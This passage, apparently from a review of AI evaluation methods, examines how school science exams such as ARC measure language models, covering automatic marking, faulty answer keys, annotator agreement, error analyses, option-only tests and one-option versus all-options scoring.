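The gap should be smaller on easy material, because a model that answers 95% of questions correctly without options can gain at most five points from seeing them. Even on questions about the day's news, where models may have to find unfamiliar facts, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a gap of only about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 22% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

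The closest recent evidence for school science comes from *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions without answer options. Seven models scored above 90% at both levels. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored 94% and 96%, about the same as its 95.4% on ARC's Challenge Set with options.

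These scores may be somewhat too high. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers dropped any on which a panel of three other models disagreed, which would have removed some of the hard ones. One panel member, gpt-oss-120b, then took the test and got the top score, 98%. Another, Nemotron 3 Super, marked all the answers. Still, the results make it unlikely that current models rely heavily on answer options for ordinary school science.

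### Using language models as markers

Most of these comparisons would be too expensive if people had to mark every answer, so automatic marking needs to be reliable. Its reliability depends first on whether the marker has a correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it had the correct answer and 0.72 without it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the correct answer.

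On the other two benchmarks, when strong models marked answers without a correct answer to compare against, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers, which would inflate scores. Comparing an answer with a correct one is usually easier than judging whether it is true, and Humanity's Last Exam already marks answers by comparison.

When given the correct answer, models mark short factual answers about as well as people do. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with two people at marking 400 short answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

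Models that mark answers can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model marking answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. It gave the system being tested a score of 62.1%, when people would have given it 72%.

Errors of this kind can create a gap between free answers and multiple choice where none exists. If a system's true accuracy is p, and the marker rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the reported score is

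p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

With r = 15% and f = 3%, the legal marker would give a system with a true accuracy of 95% a score of only 81%. Markers of science facts are probably more lenient, and Myrzakhan and colleagues found errors in fewer than 5% of the 100 marks they checked. An error rate of 5% could still explain a large part of GPT-4's 11-point gap on ARC.

#### Marking explanations

Answers to the written questions on a Regents exam are harder to mark than two-word answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models mark 10,804 short science answers from students as correct or incorrect, and their marks matched the human marks only 75% to 78% of the time.

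In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark science answers from the Massachusetts state exams, one of ARC's sources, using the official marking guide and sample answers. The models matched the official mark 54% to 58% of the time and came within one point 93% to 96% of the time. Being within one point is a lenient standard when a question is worth only a few points. Some of the researchers work for a vendor, Colleague AI.

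Marking a language model's answers may be easier than these figures suggest, because students leave more answers vague or half-finished than models do. Errors on single questions can also partly cancel out over a whole exam. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) compared models with human markers on a university computer-science exam that 570 students took. The best model's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human markers differed from each other by 2.61.

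When Habibullah and colleagues added a short instruction to be a "strict grader", 14 of 17 openly available models gave marks that were off by an average of at least 8 points, and three stopped marking altogether. A few words in the marker's instructions can change a score by more than the options do. Anyone who reports an AI system's score on written answers should publish those instructions and have people mark a sample of the same answers.

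## What the questions require, and where systems fail

Even a well-marked exam measures common sense only if its questions require it. Clark and Etzioni thought school science questions often do, but Davis thought a program could pass with very little common sense.

### The argument over common sense

Clark and Etzioni's argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent machine should be able to answer many kinds of questions, including complex ones. It should have common sense and knowledge of the world, and it should be able to acquire new knowledge on a large scale.
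2. Exams contain many kinds of questions at many levels of difficulty, so no single trick will answer them all.
3. Examiners rarely ask about common sense directly, but students often need it to reach the answer.
4. A machine that passed would therefore have several of the skills that people associate with intelligence, though it would not necessarily be intelligent.

Davis begins with the way examiners choose their questions:

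1. Examiners want to tell students apart, so they don't ask questions that everyone would get right.
2. They therefore leave out whatever "any fool knows".
3. Computers find different things difficult than people do, and may lack exactly this knowledge.
4. A program could therefore pass the exam without understanding the subject.

Both sides accept that no examiner will ask whether you can fold a watermelon to fit it into a bag, but they disagree about whether other questions test the same kind of knowledge indirectly.

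In Clark and Etzioni's main example, a student takes two identical plants in the same soil with the same amount of water and puts one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. The examinee must say whether the experiment tests the plants' response to light, air, water or soil. To answer, a person has to know that a sunny window provides light, that a dark room has none, and even the obvious fact that a plant put near a window is then near the window.

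But a program may not need every fact that a person would use. "Sunny" and "dark" both relate to light, and a program trained on many descriptions of experiments could learn to choose whatever differs between the two cases. Clark and Etzioni noted that searching and word-counting did poorly on such questions, which rules out those two simple methods but doesn't show that every successful method must include common sense.

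Another of their examples is harder for Davis to dismiss. A student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking, and the question is which property the student can most likely identify: shape, colour, ability to reflect light or ability to conduct electricity. This tests nearly the same knowledge as two items on Davis's own list of things that exams omit: that you can't see with your eyes closed, and that you can feel things in the dark.

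Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, later conceded that exams sometimes test such knowledge implicitly, but "only sporadically and with poor coverage". Coverage varies a lot between exams. In a practice test for the SAT physics exam, which American students take for college admission, Davis found that only 8 of 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, while practically all the questions on New York's grade 4 exam did. Davis's narrower complaint about the grade 4 exam was that its few physics questions covered a rather random selection of topics.

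Davis proposed instead writing new questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. One asks when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again. Others ask about changes to a standard chemistry experiment, in which oxygen bubbles up into an upside-down beaker of water. If the beaker had a hole in its base, the water would run out. If all the containers were steel, the chemistry would be the same, but nobody could see how much gas had collected. Clark and Etzioni objected that people who invent such questions will favour their own idea of common sense, whereas exams are naturally diverse.

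By 2019 the Aristo team had accepted much of Davis's criticism. Clark and colleagues wrote that exams don't directly test simple counting, reasoning about time or obviously impossible situations, and that Aristo would probably do poorly on such questions. In 2015 Davis knew of no program that could answer "Can you fold a watermelon?", but current language models answer it easily. Researchers learned this by asking the models such questions, and could not have inferred it from a high exam score alone.

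Clark and Etzioni also wrote that some people might claim existing data-driven methods needed only more data and computing power to pass, and if so, "that in itself would be a startling result". Aristo's 91.6% three years later came mostly from language models trained on large amounts of text.

### The bicycle question

Davis also doubted that the examiners' answers were always right. The best-known example is the bicycle question, whose expected answer is that the smooth road has "less friction". Clark and Etzioni used it to illustrate reasoning with a simple model, in which a smoother road means less friction and less friction means more speed. Davis argued in 2014 that the physics was wrong, but in 2018 Clark and colleagues presented the question as one of two "typical" Challenge questions.

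A bicycle needs friction and can hardly be ridden on ice. Once the tyres grip, more friction should make little difference, because the part of the wheel touching the road is momentarily at rest and doesn't slide. Davis suggested that rough roads are slow because they move the bicycle up and down too much. Physicists have since modelled this effect, which *Cycling on rough roads* (2024) calls "roughness resistance" and compares with two other forces that slow a cyclist, rolling resistance and air drag.

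The question still has a best answer, "less friction". People often use "friction" for anything that resists motion. A physicist would choose this answer by elimination, because the other options are that the smooth road has more friction, more gravity or less gravity. But a system using the faulty rule that friction always slows things down gets the same point as one that correctly models how wheels work.

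That rule misleads people too. In *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (2016), physics students had to predict the final speed of a spinning wheel after it fell onto a surface. Many were convinced that friction could not increase the wheel's forward speed, although friction pushes such a wheel forward. One thought the wheel would end up moving faster on ice.

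### Flawed questions and scores near 100%

Some questions have no right answer. According to the New York State Education Department's *Important Notice* (2026), typographical errors left questions 20 and 21 of the June 18, 2026 biology exam without a correct option, and teachers had to give every student credit for both. Newsday reported that students who took the Spanish version of the earth science exam also got automatic credit for one question because of a translation error. On June 24, the department replaced an inaccurate chemistry answer key about two and a half hours after the exam began. In its *Important Notice* (2026) on the chemistry exam, it told schools to discard any earlier copy.

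Teachers receive these corrections, but a researcher who copies the questions and the first answer key into a dataset may not. Suppose a share f of the questions have a wrong key. If a system answers a fraction a of the sound questions correctly and happens to match the key on a fraction m of the flawed ones, its reported score is

a(1 − f) + mf.

The biology exam had 32 multiple-choice questions, according to NY Science Standards Wiki. A system that answered the 30 sound questions correctly but never matched the faulty key on the other two would score 93.8%. If it guessed on those two and the key listed one option for each, it would average 95.3%.

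Such errors matter more as scores rise, because they can account for a larger share of the questions a system misses. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average label-error rate of 3.3% across ten major benchmarks. Nobody has established the rate for ARC, but at 3.3%, about 39 of the Challenge Set's 1,172 test questions would have wrong keys. Aristo scored 64.3% and missed about 418 questions, so wrong keys could explain at most 9% of its errors. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% and missed only about 54, so wrong keys could explain up to 72%.

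Audits of other benchmarks have found similar proportions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the benchmarks examined, most of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked answers to six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases they audited to the benchmark. But models also make real mistakes. After the faulty questions in the first study were removed or corrected, almost every model still failed some questions on almost every benchmark. Yuan and colleagues examined 695 questions with images that all twelve of their models had missed, and found that 27.8% were defective, while the other 72% were apparently just hard.

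#### Finding the faulty answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to look for wrong keys without rereading every question. Normally, stronger models are more likely to agree with the key. If the key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to disagree with it. Land and Bikel describe each question with a curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

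P is the probability that a model with ability θ agrees with the key. The question's difficulty is b, and a (here not an accuracy) is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The number c is the value of P for very weak models, and d is its value for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flag the question if the curve with d = 0 fits the models' answers better.

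They applied this method to seven benchmarks, not including ARC, using answers from 114 models. GPT-5.4, a language model, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels, after weighing the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct label and this check may confirm the mistake.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also reveal contamination. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to rate other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. A researcher who knew which ARC answers were wrong could run the same check on ARC, because a model that reproduces many of those errors has probably learned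 the key.

Other flawed questions reward a system for missing the flaw. A question on the 2014 grade 4 exam gives the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asks students to predict the fifth. The intended answer is 54, although real temperatures don't rise steadily by three degrees a week. Davis observed that it is much easier to write a program that continues the sequence than one that detects that the question is nonsense.

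### Sorting questions by knowledge and reasoning

People have labelled samples of ARC questions to find out what the test requires more generally. In 2018, Clark and colleagues sorted 100 Challenge questions into eight types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning. They warned that the group sizes were approximate because they depended on someone's judgment of each question's main difficulty.

Boratko and colleagues thought that this first attempt lacked clear definitions and any measure of how reliable the labels were. They defined every type and had ten annotators label Challenge questions, with at least three annotators per question. For knowledge, the annotators imagined an ideal source of information and said what a person would need from it. For reasoning, they said how a competent student with access to Wikipedia would solve the problem. Annotators could give a question several labels,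 in order of importance.

Boratko and colleagues then combined the annotators' rankings to find the main label for each of 199 questions. The main type of knowledge was basic facts for 39% of the questions, causes and processes for 20%, experiments for 13%, definitions for 12% and the purpose of something for 11%. Algebra and physical models accounted for 3% each. About half the questions therefore depended mainly on a simple fact or definition. The main types of reasoning were more varied:

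| Main type of reasoning | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question logic (makes sense only with the options) | 63 | Which item is not made from a material grown in nature? |
| Linguistic matching | 38 | Which description fits a mineral? |
| Hypothetical | 27 | Where would Earth have to be if the Sun were larger? |
| Explanation from one fact | 25 | Why can steam cook food? |
| Multi-hop (combining two or more facts) | 19 | Which property of a mineral can a person see? |
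| Comparison | 11 | How does a red star differ from the Sun? |
| Algebra | 8 | What is the resistance of a 72-watt device? |
| Physical model | 7 | Where will a sidewalk feel hottest? |
| Analogy | 1 | Which body system resembles messenger molecules in a cell? |

Multi-hop reasoning is the main label for 10% of the questions, which is surprisingly few for a set meant to require more than search. This is partly because the instructions required annotators to rank any other suitable label above multi-hop reasoning and linguistic matching.

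#### How far the annotators agreed

Boratko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which, like Scott's π, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, and E is the share that would agree by chance. The paper reports 0.342 for knowledge, counting only each annotator's first choice, and describes this as good, though it is "fair" on a widely used scale. All the annotators of a question chose the same knowledge label on 64 of 192 questions.

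For reasoning, they reported a κ of −0.683 and concluded that the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. That number must be a mistake, because κ cannot fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators. The published counts imply that about 33% of pairs agreed, compared with about 15% expected by chance. This gives a κ of about 0.21, assuming three annotators per question. The same calculation for knowledge gives 0.34, as published.

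Annotators agreed on reasoning labels more than chance would predict, but only weakly. At least one annotator ranked multi-hop first on 45 questions, but a majority did so on only six, and no question had a unanimous multi-hop label. Reported scores on ARC's "multi-hop questions" therefore rely on a category that trained readers could not apply consistently.

The labels were also little help in identifying which questions programs got wrong. None of the six systems that Boratko and colleagues tested scored well above chance on any large category, and the highest scores were on categories with only a few questions.

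#### Why the reasoning depends on the facts

The annotators may have disagreed partly because people can need different reasoning to answer the same question. On Boratko and colleagues' redwood question, for example, a student who has read how trees change energy uses linguistic matching, while one who has read only how plants in general change energy uses multi-hop reasoning.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, make a similar point about the bicycle question. An examinee who already believes that rough surfaces increase friction and that friction impedes motion can deduce the expected answer, even though the question seems to need everyday experience. Whether the answer is a deduction therefore depends on what the examinee already believes.

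Researchers can easily check this in a search-based system by reading the sentences it found. A language model provides no such list, and its training data may have included the exact statement about trees, the general one about plants, or the question itself with its answer. So the label "multi-hop" doesn't establish that a language model combined facts to answer a question.

### Why Aristo got questions wrong

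Aristo's language models received retrieved sentences along with each question, so its developers could check whether the right information had been there. In 2019 Clark and colleagues did this for 30 of the 248 questions it got wrong in the dev set:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No support for the right answer | 17 (57%) | What is one difference between an eagle and a pelican? |
| Reading comprehension | 8 (27%) | Which statement about plants is an opinion? |
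| Good support for the right answer, but a wrong choice | 4 (13%) | What is the best unit for distances to other solar systems? |
| Support for a wrong answer | 1 (3%) | Which object will most likely float? |

On the question about distances, Aristo found a sentence saying that people often measure distances to the stars in light-years. But it also found one about astronomical units, which people use within the Solar System, and chose astronomical units as its answer. On the floating question, it chose a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball because one retrieved sentence mentioned a rubber ball that might float. The question asks which object is most likely to float, but Aristo rated each option separately and could not compare them directly.

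Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo will answer the vast majority of questions correctly if it retrieves suitable knowledge. The errors alone are not enough to show this, because it also depends on how often Aristo had good support when it was right. But the claim is plausible. If 13% of all 248 errors had good support, that is about 33 errors. Aristo answered the other 903 dev questions correctly. Even if it had good support for only a third of those, it would have been wrong on about 10% of the questions with good support.

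This agrees with Boratko and colleagues' experiment, in which a reading model improved by 42 percentage points when it received sentences that people had chosen. In 2018 and 2019, these systems seem to have had more trouble finding the right facts than using them. However, the sample of Aristo's errors is small, so the 95% interval for the share with no support is wide, from about 39% to 73%.

The "no support" category also includes some failures of reasoning. The question about eagles and pelicans says that they belong to the same family and asks for one difference between them. The answer is how they catch food. No sentence in Aristo's text collection compares the two birds, but the collection might have contained the necessary facts about each. A better system would have recognised that the question calls for a comparison, looked up each bird separately and compared the results.

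More text would not have helped with the reading-comprehension errors. In one of these questions, a student gives fungus samples different amounts of garlic but the same amounts of agar and light. Aristo had to identify the independent variable, which is the thing the experimenter deliberately changes, and it chose the amount of growth instead of the amount of garlic. Clark and Etzioni had said that the question about plants and windows required the same understanding of experiments. Aristo could score above 90% on the grade 8 exam and still fail a question that needed this skill. One error doesn't show that it lacked the skill altogether, since the error may have come only from the term "independent variable".

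When AristoRoBERTa was wrong, an average of 76% of Aristo's other solvers were wrong too. Random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time, so the other solvers did about as well as guessing on these questions.

### What newer models get wrong

Current language models have read far more text than Aristo could search, so missing facts should cause fewer of their errors. Evidence from 2025 suggests this is the case, but the models tested are now outdated.

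*ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) examined 36 errors on a school earth science exam that included diagrams. A wrong answer with two causes counted as half an error for each. Misreading an image or another part of the question accounted for 43% of the errors, bad reasoning for 25%, missing or invented knowledge for 17%, and misapplied concepts for 15%. The strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made only six errors. Four were misreadings and one and a half were failures of reasoning. Knowledge and concepts together accounted for the remaining half, compared with seven and a half errors for the weaker GPT-4o.

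*MMSciBench* (2025) examined 240 wrong answers to Chinese mathematics and science questions and attributed 77.1% of them to faulty reasoning. None of its five error categories covered missing knowledge, so any errors of that kind were counted under another category. The sample also came only from questions that every model had failed, which probably favoured long, difficult problems over questions about simple facts.

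Small models still have trouble with the science itself. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025), a program built on a language model analyzed small models' errors on the ARC Challenge Set and mainly described inaccurate recall of scientific facts and failure to apply physical principles. These descriptions could fit almost any wrong answer to a science question, so it is hard to tell from them which weakness matters more.

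The strongest models make few errors on ARC, and some of those probably come from faulty answer keys. A sample of 30 of their errors, like the one taken from Aristo, could consist mostly of bad questions.

### Asking for the facts behind an answer

When a model gets nearly everything right, researchers can learn more by checking the reasons for its correct answers. Several datasets therefore include the facts that lead to each answer. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from OpenBookQA, in which three facts explain why heat travels through steel: steel is made of metal, metal is a thermal conductor, and heat travels through a thermal conductor.

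WorldTree, from 2018, provides explanations for more than 2,000 school science questions. Each explanation is a graph that links facts from a shared collection. EntailmentBank, from 2021, arranges facts in a tree. Two or more simple facts lead to an intermediate conclusion, which is combined with others until they lead to the answer. The questions come from ARC and the supporting facts from WorldTree.

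*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) shows what a chain looks like for a question about friction. Kelly slides a flat rock across a frozen pond, and the rock slows down. The question asks for the cause, and the chain has three steps:

1. Sliding is a kind of movement, and a rock slides across the pond, so the rock slides across the pond.
2. Friction occurs when two objects move against each other, and the rock and the pond are both objects, so friction occurs.
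3. Friction reduces an object's speed, so it slows the rock.

The answer is right and follows from the second and third steps. The first step only repeats information given in the question, which someone marking only the answer would never notice. Marking the chain means deciding whether to deduct marks for a useless but harmless step.

Chains are also hard to mark because a question can have several good explanations. For the redwood question, a system could use one fact about trees or two facts about plants. If the dataset lists only the longer explanation, a marker who requires an exact match will reject the shorter one. Some researchers therefore check one step at a time. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits EntailmentBank's trees into single steps, each with a few premises and one conclusion.

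Systems that must support their answers with listed facts have done fairly well. In *Bonsai* (2025), an earlier system, TreeWise, answered 79.2% of a sample of 1,000 EntailmentBank questions correctly, and the Bonsai system scored higher. But Bonsai estimates how likely a conclusion is, while TreeWise tries to guarantee that each conclusion follows from its premises. *Bonsai* acknowledges that TreeWise's stricter output may be better for school science, where the facts are clear. The researchers gave both systems WorldTree's collection of 11,941 facts, so neither had to search the open web.

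More recent work has extended the task beyond exams. In *ARCHE* (2025), models must lay out the reasoning in the introductions of scientific papers as a tree. The *EduExplain* (2026) benchmark tests how well systems find the facts needed to explain something to a learner and arrange the explanation as a storyboard.

A model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2024 study of language models on two sets of questions that required several facts. The models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their written reasoning was. The gap was larger for bigger models in that study, but when Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 newer models on formal proofs, they found that it shrank for the best and largest ones.

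They chose formal proofs because a program can check every step, and because models can't rely much on remembered facts when working with abstract symbols. Even strong models often made errors in their proofs that they could recognise when shown the faulty step alone. School science explanations are harder to check this way because they rely on everyday words such as "friction", whose meaning in the bicycle question is disputed.

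## Experiments that change the questions

A model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer, so researchers also change one thing about the exam questions, test the model again and compare the scores. Some changes, such as hiding the question, should make the right answer impossible to find, so a high score means that the model is getting it from somewhere else. Other changes, such as reordering the options, shouldn't matter, so a large drop means that the model depended on a detail unrelated to science.

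### Hiding the question

Clark and colleagues trained a new copy of AristoRoBERTa on the answer options alone, without the questions or retrieved sentences, to test whether the wording of the options gave the answers away. People who write questions for pay, for example, may use stock words such as "not" more often in wrong options. A network can learn this pattern from the training set and then score points without using the questions.

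The retrained network scored 38% on the test questions, against a chance level of 25%. A version without retraining scored 35% when it saw only the options. The test sets contain about 4,200 questions, so luck cannot explain these scores, and the options must contain some clues. But the clues are weak, since the correction for guessing reduces 38% to 17%. Scores were slightly higher at grade 12, possibly because longer options allow more wording that gives away the answer. Clark and colleagues concluded that it is hard to choose the right answer without reading the question.

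That conclusion was fair for a system from 2019, but later language models do better. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four openly available models on three benchmarks, including 1,165 questions from ARC's Challenge Set. They showed each model some solved examples containing only the options and the correct letter, then the options of a new question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. Larger models tended to score higher.

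They also trained an older network, T5, on the options from ARC's train questions, and it did hardly better than always choosing the most common letter. The language models were therefore probably using knowledge from pretraining, not habits of ARC's question writers. Aristo's network did better, at 38%, but it could learn from about 4,000 train questions of all kinds, while T5 had only about 1,000 from the Challenge Set.

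#### How models answer without the question

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the test. They kept each question but left the options blank, removed them or replaced all four with the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This makes it unlikely that they had memorised the letters, but a model could still have learned the right option from a copy of the question with its options in another order.

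The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. The researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, again without the question. On ARC, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably also comparing the options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

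The third was that the models inferred the original question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In one case, a model wrote a question about what would happen if demand for lumber was high and the supply of trees was low. The original question was about how people who need boards might be affected by logging companies that do not plant seedlings.

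In a sample of 100 cases, LLaMA-2, the largest of the four models, wrote a question with the same meaning as the original 28 times. Another 57 of its questions were different but answerable, and 15 were unanswerable. A person then answered the questions, getting partial credit when several options fitted. The average scores were 100% for the matching questions, 29.3% for the different ones and zero for the unanswerable ones. Someone who knew all the science and had only LLaMA-2's guesses at the questions would therefore score

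0.28 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.293 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45%. More than half of that would come from questions the model had correctly reconstructed.

#### Reasoning models

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models the options from 1,000 ARC questions. Each model took the test twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7%, which is 41% after the correction for guessing. The scores of six other models show how little the reasoning added:

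| Model | Options only, direct answer | Options only, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% |

Balepur and colleagues argue that such scores need not be a sign of shortcuts. Many researchers take them as one, because a model that can answer without the question may also ignore the question when it has one. The team read 180 samples of the reasoning that three models wrote when given only the options. In one sample, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource, inferred that the question was about renewable resources, and chose trees. A student given only the options might do the same, and would need to know some science to do it.

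Other correct answers did come from shortcuts. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly picked the engine, because that was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. The question asked which could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

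Such superficial cues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers than behind right ones. When the models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases with right answers and 9% of those with wrong ones. A gap is expected, because a model that guesses the right question will usually get the right answer. The meaning of these figures also depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the models chose their answers. The reasoning passed several checks. For example, when the researchers duplicated an option or replaced one with nonsense, the models either mentioned the change or switched their answer. Balepur and colleagues still treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

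Whichever side is right, 25% is too low a baseline for a system that knows school science. If a model can score 56% from the options alone, a score of 60% with the questions included is little evidence that it used them. A score of 95% is much stronger evidence, because it is 39 points higher than the model's score from the options alone.

### Adding wrong options

Clark and colleagues also made the questions harder by adding wrong options. For each four-option question, they tried many wrong options, looking for ones that led Aristo to answer incorrectly, until the question had eight options. They then retrained Aristo on the new questions and tested it again. Its scores fell by about 10 points on average.

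Some of that fall was inevitable, because a guess among eight options is right half as often as a guess among four. Under the simple model behind the correction for guessing, going from four options to eight would lower a score of 90% to 88%, and a score of 65% to 59%. Aristo's scores fell by more than this on average, so the new distractors must also have misled it on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

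Clark and colleagues reasoned that adding wrong answer options should hardly affect a system that has mastered the material. They considered the drop in Aristo's score small, but took it as a sign that the system still had weaknesses.

The retraining makes the result hard to interpret. Aristo may have learned more science from the harder questions, or it may have learned to recognise the added wrong options by their style. Style can reveal a lot about which answer is correct. In HellaSwag, a common-sense test that Balepur and colleagues used in 2024, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, and T5 scored 72.1% from the options alone. Running the eight-option test without the questions would show how much of Aristo's score came from recognising the added wrong options.

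### Showing the options one at a time or together

Researchers can also keep the options the same but change how many the model is shown at once. In all-options scoring, the model gets the question with all its lettered options, as a student would, and answers with a letter. In one-option scoring, the software gives the model the question, calculates separately for each option how likely the model is to continue with that option's text, and picks the most likely one.

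*MIRA* (2026) describes a typical version of one-option scoring. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If an option consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ and has L characters, its score is

(1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)],

where each probability depends on the question and on the tokens before it. Dividing by L keeps the method from favouring short options. Suppose one option has 10 characters and two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and another has 36 characters and six tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The sums of the natural logarithms are −4.6 and −7.2, so the shorter option would win, although the model found each of its tokens less likely. After division, the scores are −0.46 and −0.20, and the longer option wins.

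*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared the two methods on ARC. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge Set with one-option scoring and 93% with all-options scoring. Across the models tested, switching to all-options scoring raised Challenge scores by as much as 35 points. Easy scores rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank by up to a factor of six. Borchmann concluded that the Challenge Set had seemed so difficult for language models mainly because of the scoring method.

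Some multiple-choice questions are hard to answer without seeing all the options. One of Borchmann's examples asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse or an elephant. In other questions, a model can judge each option separately, such as whether a jar of pickles contains only a solution. Borchmann had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the ARC questions into these two groups. It put 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set in the first group.

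Even if these estimates are right, they don't explain the whole difference. If Llama could only guess on that 31% of the Challenge questions and answered 93% of the rest correctly, it would have scored 72% with one-option scoring, 8 points more than it did. One-option scoring probably has another weakness. It measures how natural an option sounds after the question, so a correct answer in unusual wording can score lower than a wrong one in familiar wording.

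#### How developers changed methods

Developers seldom said which method they had used. Borchmann therefore ran their models both ways and checked which result was closer to the published score:

| Model | Published Challenge score | Measured, one-option | Measured, all-options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
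| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0% | 60.1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4% | 70.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek seem to have switched to all-options scoring between one model and the next. According to the published figures, Llama improved by 35.5 points from version 2 to version 3. When both versions are scored the same way, it improved by 6.8 points with one-option scoring or 11.7 points with all-options scoring. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from the change of method.

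Comparisons between companies' models were also distorted. Google's Gemma 2 27B appeared to be more than 21 points behind Llama 3 70B. In Borchmann's own tests, it was about one point behind with all-options scoring and slightly ahead with one-option scoring.

*MIRA* still used one-option scoring in November 2026, for models that had only been pretrained. Such models may not yet be able to follow an instruction to reply with a letter, but this method gets a usable answer from them anyway. The scores are not comparable with the 95% that small assistant models now get when they see all the options.

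#### A different result with ratings

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, also showed models one option at a time, but instead of calculating how likely the text was, they asked for a rating from 0 to 100. The option with the highest rating became the model's answer. On the Challenge Set's 1,172 test questions, this changed scores much less than in Borchmann's experiment:

| Model | All options together | One option at a time, rated |
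|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 93.9% when it saw the options one at a time. It would have scored about 74% if it could only guess on the 31% of questions that GPT-4o had identified, so many of those questions must be answerable without seeing the options side by side. For example, when asked which animal has the greatest mass, a model can rate an elephant 95, a puppy 10 and a lizard 2, each without knowing about the others. The option with the highest rating will then usually be right, whatever the other options are.

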